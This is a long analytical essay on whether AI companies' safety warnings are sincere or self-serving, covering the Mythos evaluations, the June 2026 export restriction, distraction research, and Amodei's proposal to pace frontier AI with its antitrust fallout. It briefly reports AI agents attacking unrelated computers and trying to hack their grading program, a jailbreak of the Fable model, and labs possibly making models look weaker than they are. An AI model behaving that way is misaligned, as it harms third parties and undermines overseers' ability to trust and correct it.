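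The British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model in April. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found "a step up" over earlier models, most clearly in simulated attacks that require many steps. But, as Quinn reported, the institute could not determine whether Mythos could do much against well-defended systems. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which steers people towards work on catastrophic risks, had been among those raising the alarm. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50" on the question.

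So Anthropic was right about exploits and may have overstated the rest. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that wide access to them would force companies to repair flaws much faster. The warning could still have been good advertising, but outside tests found a large part of the danger, which is evidence against the claim that Anthropic made it up to impress customers.

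### Risk words and share sales

Other critics look at how often and when a company talks about danger. In June 2026 the Financial Times counted words related to risk, regulation and safety in what Anthropic and OpenAI had published that year. According to Digital Today, the analysis covered official statements, social media posts and articles, including those of the two chief executives. Anthropic and Amodei used such words five times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.6 times for OpenAI and Altman.

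| Word | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 336 | 30 |
| Safeguard | 121 | 33 |
| Vulnerability | 128 | 10 |

A word count can't distinguish between warnings, exaggerations and product descriptions. Anthropic used the three words in the table 585 times and OpenAI used them 73 times, a ratio of eight to one. "Vulnerability" is an ordinary technical term in cybersecurity, and Anthropic spent the spring promoting a model that finds vulnerabilities, but leaving that word out only lowers the ratio to about seven to one.

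The gap is a problem for the view that fear sells AI in general. OpenAI offers similar models to many of the same customers, and in April both companies were considering selling shares to the public within the year. If talk of danger attracted buyers and investors, OpenAI had the same reason to use it, but it was asking for less of it. After a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house that month, Altman called on people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) reported that the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wanted industry leaders to tone down their language. Companies don't usually ask their industry to stop advertising that works. Platformer found Altman's request hollow after a decade of alarming statements, and OpenAI may have found fear useful until voters began to turn against AI.

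Perhaps warnings of danger attract customers only for a company with a reputation for caution. Anthropic tells customers that the technology is dangerous and that Anthropic can be trusted with it, and a competitor can't easily copy the second claim. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls the company's image of responsibility "both a moral claim and a competitive moat". This theory is better than the general one that fear sells for any AI company, and it fits the word count.

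The New Republic's argument also relies on timing. In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay on the dangers of AI, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. By May it was reportedly seeking tens of billions more at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Bode predicted in *Selling You The End Of The World* that the doomsday claims would get louder as OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company prepared to sell shares.

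Investors rarely agree to put in $30 billion on seventeen days' notice, so the talks had probably begun before the essay came out. A company that publishes something alarming every few weeks and raises money several times a year will often do one soon after the other. Critics could make a stronger case by showing that the warnings become more frequent before each funding round and less frequent after it, but neither The New Republic nor Bode attempts this.

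### The restriction of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with extra safeguards, to the public. Three days later the US Department of Commerce used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply and suspended both models for all users. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that made Fable reveal information about software flaws. Agencies in the same department had tested Fable and approved its launch days before. The order didn't apply to OpenAI, although its models had shown comparable abilities.

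Some people blamed Anthropic's own warnings. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said Amodei was reaping what he had sown. EFF, a digital rights group, wrote that the company had contributed to public anxiety and that Mythos was not uniquely dangerous enough to justify special controls. A Bloomberg report on the Bulgarian site Investor.bg gives LeCun some support, saying White House officials had taken Anthropic's warnings about Mythos seriously.

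The government gave a different reason. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's response to concerns about Fable. David Sacks, by then no longer AI czar, likewise said that Anthropic had played down the jailbreak when partners reported it. If they are right, Anthropic lost access to its market because it showed too little alarm about a particular flaw. Both that response and the warnings about Mythos probably mattered, since officials who had never heard that Mythos was dangerous might have paid less attention to a jailbreak in its sister model.

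The Commerce Department lifted the controls in late June, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The direct loss was probably modest for a company of Anthropic's size. In April its sales were running at about $30 billion a year, or nearly $600 million a week, so if the suspended models brought in a tenth of that, each week of the suspension cost it about $60 million. The threat to its valuation was much greater. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their most advanced models. Anthropic was worth about $900 billion at the time, so even a 1% fall would have meant a loss of $9 billion.

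If the warnings were only advertising, this would probably have made the company quieter about danger. Before June, executives might have thought that such talk carried no risk. Afterwards they knew that officials could act on it, and they had a share sale to protect. Yet in September, with that sale expected within weeks, Amodei called for a slower pace at the frontier, and Altman, who had mocked Anthropic in April, supported him. Anthropic's leaders may still have thought the publicity was worth the risk.

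The narrower theory, in which Anthropic markets AI as dangerous but itself as a good manager of the danger, explains the events of June better. A company with that message would emphasise the hazards of AI in general and play down failures of its own safeguards. During the dispute, Anthropic did argue that rival models also had the ability in question. This doesn't contradict its announcement in April that Mythos was too capable to release, though critics can contrast the two statements. The jailbreak revealed information about software flaws, and finding flaws is the skill in which Epoch AI was least sure that Mythos had a large lead. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also told The Irish Times that nobody can fully prevent jailbreaks and that the government should expect similar things from OpenAI's and Google's models.

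Anthropic had also given up sales by keeping Mythos from most customers between April and June, though perhaps fewer than it seemed. Dresser's memo said that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power. If so, the company might have been unable to serve the model to everyone anyway.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI companies, makes both the advertising and the diversion charge. In remarks to the BBC quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she described the warnings as "unsubstantiated claims of power" that also distract people from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

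*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, makes the historical case for this view. It begins with the American cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by saying that more research was needed. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophes, while AI companies do something new by pointing to enormous future harms, which make present ones look small.

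His evidence comes mostly from Europe. In 2021, the European Commission's documents on AI risk discussed proven harms such as discrimination and did not mention the collapse of society. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and others called for a pause in training new models, then continued training them. That September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction in a speech and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. She later pushed to weaken the Act.

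The sequence is suggestive, but parts of it are weak evidence. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the call for a pause, so it reveals little about their strategy. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 still covered present harms, including discrimination in hiring and unlabelled deepfakes. The Commission's main proposal to loosen it came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and the Commission defended it as a way to reduce costs for business. Müller and Spielkamp write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously as well as current ones.

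The military version of the charge is about people AI may already be helping to kill. The Intercept's *Musk Warns of Killer AI* (2026) contrasts Musk's testimony in court that AI "could kill us all" with the industry's defence contracts. Google agreed that same week to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. The article also cites the Washington Post's finding that Anthropic's Claude had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the more technical argument that new ways of setting acceptable risk for AI have weakened older principles of safety engineering, under which many AI systems would count as too unsafe for military use.

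Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, writes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the public knows little about AI companies' military work, and that the policies are deliberately vague so that executives can decide later. OpenAI banned all military use when she joined in 2021 and dropped the ban in 2024. When Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that a Pentagon trial of drone swarms was using OpenAI's models, the company answered that the trial would have to follow its usage policy. Shoker shows that the policy is ambiguous, since an AI that turns a commander's speech into instructions for drones might or might not count as helping to build a weapon.

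Shoker's account is good evidence that a present harm gets too little scrutiny. But she blames this on military secrecy and companies that want to keep their options open, not on talk of extinction. Both causes would remain if nobody mentioned superintelligence. Some of the people who worry most about AI have also objected to its military use. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who works on keeping AI systems under control, called his employer's Pentagon contract "shameful".

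Warnings about the future can also include some of the subjects they supposedly crowd out. According to The New Republic, the five dangers in Amodei's January essay include authoritarian political control, economic disruption and extreme concentration of wealth. Copyright isn't on the list, but disputes over it continue in court. The Intercept itself sued OpenAI in 2024 for using its articles to train ChatGPT, and an executive's warnings about extinction aren't grounds for dismissing such a claim.

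Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the distraction argument as a series of steps. According to the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. The argument's conclusion is that these effects distract from present harms. The researchers examined whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

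Most of the links are weak. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risk. This is roughly the opposite of what the argument would suggest. The paper concedes that some distraction is possible. For instance, a company might have to choose between cleaning biased material out of its training data and working on a problem that matters only for more advanced systems.

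Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, so he has a stake in the answer. The paper cites steady or growing public interest in AI ethics, and continued funding for it, as signs that present harms have not lost attention. But interest might have grown faster if nobody had talked about extinction.

### What 10,800 people thought after reading the headlines

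An experiment can deal with that gap by showing alarming headlines to some people and not to others. Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments in 2024 and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

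Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in content. All participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

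The table compares people who read about existential risks with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
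| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and in most comparisons they did not make people less worried about immediate harm. In the first study, they increased worry about immediate harm. The exception is the 0.42-point fall in that worry in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance and is the paper's best evidence for the distraction argument. The third study repeated the question with a larger sample and found no such fall. In every group of that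 study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes the public stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about institutions. People answering a survey can worry more about everything at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited hours for hearings and a newspaper has only one front page, so more attention to one subject can mean less for another. Hoes and Gilardi also measured the effect of a single set of headlines, whereas the public has been hearing about extinction for years.

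Another study suggests that warnings of extinction would be a poor way to divert the public from present harms such as unemployment. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns based on existential risk had not mobilised people for long, and that concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Their lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI and so has a practical interest in learning which messages work.

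### Safety techniques and legal duties

*Anti-Regulatory AI*, by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, makes the narrower accusation that companies can use technology with a protective purpose to reduce their legal duties. Neither the survey experiments nor the analysis of the distraction argument answers this accusation, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone is paying attention to extinction.

They take the idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who observed in 2003 that file-sharing services such as KaZaA designed their networks in ways that made copyright law hard to enforce. Encryption can have a similar effect. A messaging company that cannot read its users' messages protects their privacy, but it also avoids the expense of handing messages over to investigators and deciding which ones to remove. Synthetic data, which a computer generates to stand in for records about real people, may let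 a company avoid rules on consent.

While the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google argued that developers should prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies. It said that doing so would make it difficult to show that their training data met the draft's requirements or to give regulators direct access to the data. The measure would then have shielded the company from inspection as well as protecting users.

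Yew and Judge extend the argument to the tests that companies use to find dangerous abilities in their models. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that methods for assessing risk were still "nascent" and that the government should help them mature. In 2024 Amodei argued that California should not legislate "too prescriptively, too early" because the same science was immature. This argument resembles the tobacco executives' plea for more research, which Kayser-Bril thought AI companies had abandoned. It can also be fair, since a law that required an unreliable test would not protect anyone.

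The paper doesn't claim that these techniques fail to protect people, or that companies adopt them in bad faith. Encryption that keeps a company from reading private messages may be what a privacy law is meant to encourage. Legislators can test the accusation without guessing at motives by asking whether a company that uses a given technique can still prove that it obeys the law. If Google had been unable to show what was in its training data, the EU would have had to choose between changing the technique and giving up the requirement.

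## Agreements to slow down: collusion at home, containment abroad

A company can reduce competition without a law if its competitors agree to compete less. In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the leading AI companies to slow down together. Within a week, some of those companies' customers had sued them, alleging that they were running an illegal cartel. Chinese state media interpreted the proposal as a plan to hold China back, while President Trump thought it would help China win.

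### The proposal and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for pacing, which means slowing but not stopping the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

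When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now believed that an extra year or two, spent on studying current models, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
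2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

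The four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Musk also reposted an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his own July proposal for an industry-funded standards body overseen by the federal government.

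These replies committed the companies to very little. Altman promised evaluators, but none of the three men named a speed, a date or a model his company would hold back. Musk also had a commercial reason to be friendly, since Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* pointed out.

### "Go ahead"

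Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the American housing crash of 2008, called the appeals to slow AI self-serving. The Greek news site Dnews lists his four reasons in *Οικονομικά συμφέροντα πίσω από τις εκκλήσεις για φρένο στην AI;*. He argues that chatbots will never become as generally capable as people, so there is nothing to slow down. He also argues that competitors are catching up and a slowdown favours whoever is ahead, that companies about to sell shares need hype, and that a slowdown they can't prevent looks better if presented as a choice.

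Later events have undercut Burry's claim about chatbots, which he supported by saying that models like Claude would not acquire real reasoning. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196* that two months later, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. Burry's point about competitors depends on who slows down. If only Anthropic and OpenAI do, everyone else catches up faster, so the leaders benefit only if the agreement also binds their challengers. Amodei did want governments to impose evaluators on other frontier companies, which gives Burry some support.

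Burry's remarks about share sales are harder to test. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns. Burry treats a planned sale as a motive for hype and a postponed sale as something to cover up with hype, so neither would be evidence against his claim. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes better use of the timing. He thinks Amodei means what he writes, but observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also complains that each of the proposals benefits Anthropic, which wants the government to make its rivals adopt testing that it already does.

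In the post that Townhall reproduced, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they had a duopoly at the frontier and could do so whenever they liked. He argued that slowing down was also in their own interest, because a serious cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to enormous lawsuits and because customers prefer predictable models. If they insisted on their favourite regulations first, he wrote, it would look like blackmail.

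OpenAI had already done some of this. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, it had paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. But Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, writes that OpenAI then released Astra even though the outside testers couldn't tell whether it was safe. She argues that every week of delay gives rivals a chance to take customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

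### A cartel and a safety agreement in one table

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table shows a version with two AI companies. The first number in each cell is what company A gets and the second is what company B gets, with higher numbers being better.

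| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by slowing together. Without an agreement that each can trust, neither has a reason to slow first.

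The same numbers describe two companies that would like to fix prices, if "slows" is replaced with "keeps its price high" and "races" with "cuts its price". Each would profit from undercutting the other, so they need an agreement and a way to catch cheats. Showing that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma therefore doesn't show that an agreement between them would be good.

The table also shows a weakness in Sacks's advice, since a company that slows alone gets the worst result. He could reply that two companies with a large lead have little to fear from anyone but each other. But those two would then have to agree to hold back, and antitrust law exists to prevent that sort of agreement between dominant rivals. Sacks told them both that they should "agree not to build" superintelligence and stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended, and five days later they were defendants in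 an antitrust case.

The table leaves out everyone except the two companies. A price cartel makes customers pay more and gives the public nothing in return. A slowdown also hurts customers, because better models reach them later, but it may make a disaster less likely. Suppose a year of pacing costs the public $1 trillion in delayed benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The slowdown is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, so for him pacing would only have to remove about a tenth of the danger. For Burry, who sees no danger, the public would lose $1 trillion and get nothing in return. They disagree about whether the agreement would act like a cartel because they disagree about how dangerous AI is, and learning more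 about Amodei's motives would not settle that.

Agreements to slow down can also make the public less safe if they slow work on safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing for years not to compete in developing devices that reduce exhaust pollution. They settled without admitting it. AI companies that adopt a common safety standard might likewise stop trying to beat it, which would weaken the competition on safety that Amodei has long said he wants.

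### Signs that would tell them apart

Outsiders can examine an agreement's terms, but not its signers' intentions. Price-fixers usually hide their terms, though OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, announces its production limits. Amodei made his proposal in public, and his rivals answered in public. But in September none of them said how fast was too fast, so the public could not yet judge the most important term.

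Outside verification is weaker evidence against collusion than it seems, because cartels need inspectors too. The European Commission fined a Swiss consultancy, AC-Treuhand, that had audited sales figures for a chemical cartel. The inspectors in a safety agreement should report to the public or to a government, and the companies shouldn't be able to dismiss them. Karpf doubts that evaluators based at Anthropic would remain independent of people who earn several times as much. He notes that supervisors inside banks have some authority because the government put them there and can fine the bank.

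A cartel also has to keep newcomers out or give them a quota. A safety agreement has to cover newcomers too, or the most reckless company could ignore it. But it can leave a small company free to improve its models until they reach a dangerous level, and then apply the same terms to it as to the founding members. Sacks objected that evaluators would police companies far from the frontier. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported outside evaluators but insisted that open models be able to thrive and that a handful of companies not be in control.

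How an agreement ends can also help distinguish a safety measure from price-fixing, since price-fixers would like their agreements to last indefinitely. Companies that slow down to make their models safer should be able to say what evidence would let them speed up again, and an expiry date would make them justify any extension. Amodei wrote of gaining a year or two but did not propose an expiry date.

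An agreement that the companies signed at the White House on 29 September does fairly well on some of these points but doesn't commit them to slowing down. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text is public, but nobody can enforce it.

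### The subscribers' lawsuit and the waiver

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than they would if they competed are reducing the value of a subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

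Most of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the essay and the replies on 12 September. They also cite "Pacing the Frontier", a statement from late July in which employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, says senior executives were among the signatories. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the line the plaintiffs rely on, about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which describes a prisoner's dilemma. The employees offered it as a reason for government help, but the plaintiffs use it as evidence that the companies were planning to collude.

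The plaintiffs don't deny the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among profit-seeking companies determined its safety. They accept that a company may slow down on its own and, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Lawyers in class actions usually take a share of any settlement, so the accusers have a financial interest too.

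Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence that the companies made a deal. A deal in September to hold back would likely have led to fewer or later releases, but OpenAI released new versions of two models, Astra and Sol, during the autumn, and Google released Gemini Neon. The plaintiffs would have to show that these models would have come sooner or been better without a deal. None of the companies had responded when Huamani reported the case, and suits of this kind usually take years to decide.

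Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption. Critics can read Amodei's request as asking for permission to collude, but a company with good intentions would also want legal protection, because American courts don't accept good intentions as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court decided against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers said that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court ruled that nobody may defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Amodei's argument that commercial competition makes the risks of AI worse is uncomfortably similar to the engineers' argument.

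Lobbying is much safer legally. In 1961 the same court ruled that railways had not broken antitrust law by campaigning together for laws that would hurt trucking companies. An executive who only wanted to burden rivals would therefore do better to lobby for a law than to propose a joint slowdown, which would expose his company to lawsuits.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, refused to support a waiver. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which antitrust experts answered questions. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge an agreement. That assurance would have been little help against the subscribers, because private plaintiffs can sue anyway.

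*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. A law would solve the antitrust problem, since Congress can require what companies are not allowed to agree among themselves, but it would also give the companies a chance to shape the rules in their own favour.

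Part of Amodei's second essay directly answers Sacks, who in September had accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's reply that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would not ask for this. Amodei also thinks liability is not enough by itself.

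### Who would gain from each speed limit

Companies need a way to measure AI progress before they can enforce a limit on it. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

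Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the word that comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and if it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. A limit would therefore be a floor that companies could not go below without permission.

Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Such training can make a model much better at programming, for example, without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company under a perplexity limit would also want its model to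 look less capable than it is, and it is usually easy to make a model perform worse.

A perplexity limit would hurt companies that improve their models mainly by training them on more text with more computing power, and favour those that are good at reinforcement learning. OpenAI, which already had its largest planned training run on hold in September, may have had less to lose from such a limit than it seems. Kaplan's objections would be convenient for Anthropic if its advantage lay in the earlier stage, training on text. Public information doesn't show which of the two companies the limit would hurt more. Each has now given the other figures that competitors normally keep secret.

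Other measures would benefit other companies. A cap on computing power would most hurt the companies with the most chips, such as Google, and least hurt those that do more with fewer. Anthropic, which by OpenAI's account was short of computing power in April, might do well under it. Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement would most constrain whichever company had automated the most research, and he says Anthropic is among those where this is starting to happen. But The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where a model is training its successor looks, from outside, just like one answering questions about recipes. If nobody can check whether companies are obeying the limit, it would favour the least honest one.

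### Keeping a lead over China

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" because those projects would take risks that American companies avoid, and because China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily.

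If American companies are six months ahead and cut their pace by a quarter, in a year they make nine months' worth of progress while Chinese companies make 12, and the lead shrinks to three months. After two years the lead is gone, and the Americans have gained six months for safety work, the same length as their original lead. To gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for, they would need a lead that long or some way to slow China as well. Amodei wants the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips, tighten security at its laboratories and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one.

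Chinese critics attacked this part. China Daily, quoted by Tom's Hardware, mocked a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes another state newspaper, the Global Times, describing an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. The best-known criticism called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Alberto attributes the phrase to Xi Jinping, but it seems to have come from state media.

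Amodei had put the motive in writing, so his accusers didn't have to invent it. The accusation is still incomplete, because someone can want to contain China and also be right that AI is dangerous. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but sees a deeper problem in Amodei's argument. When Amodei writes about safety, he fears that nobody will be able to control these systems, but when he writes about China, he assumes that whichever government builds them first will have a weapon that obeys it. Amodei can answer that a lead mostly gives careful developers time to make the systems controllable. That answer depends on those developers actually slowing down and using the lead for this work.

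A research paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, models such a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In one of the four outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up, which is what Amodei fears. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing might do more to slow the race than export controls. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing such evidence. The result suits the Future of Life Institute, which wants a pause.

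American companies also have conflicting interests in export controls. Nvidia loses sales when it can't sell to China, and free models create demand for its chips wherever people run them. In July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter supporting open-weight models, and Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Anthropic didn't sign. Three days later Amodei called for mandatory testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation. He also wrote, as the programmer Simon Willison noted, that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

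Anthropic stands to gain from the controls because they slow down foreign competitors that charge less, and American companies may be able to buy the chips that Nvidia can't sell in China. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the proposals in an earlier policy essay by Amodei also overlap closely with Anthropic's commercial interests. In November, Amodei endorsed three bills to tighten the controls, but this doesn't help much to identify his motive. He would want to restrict Chinese laboratories whether he feared only careless developers or only cheaper competitors.

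### Two opposite accusations

President Trump drew the opposite conclusion from Beijing's. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), while in Ireland he rejected pacing as a gift to China and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the worry about AI. On 14 September he called the whole idea a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Grech also reports that Sacks told the companies to go ahead with pacing, then warned on television the next day that China would "race ahead" if the United States paused all development. Sacks could say that a pause is different from a slower pace, but Amodei makes the same distinction.

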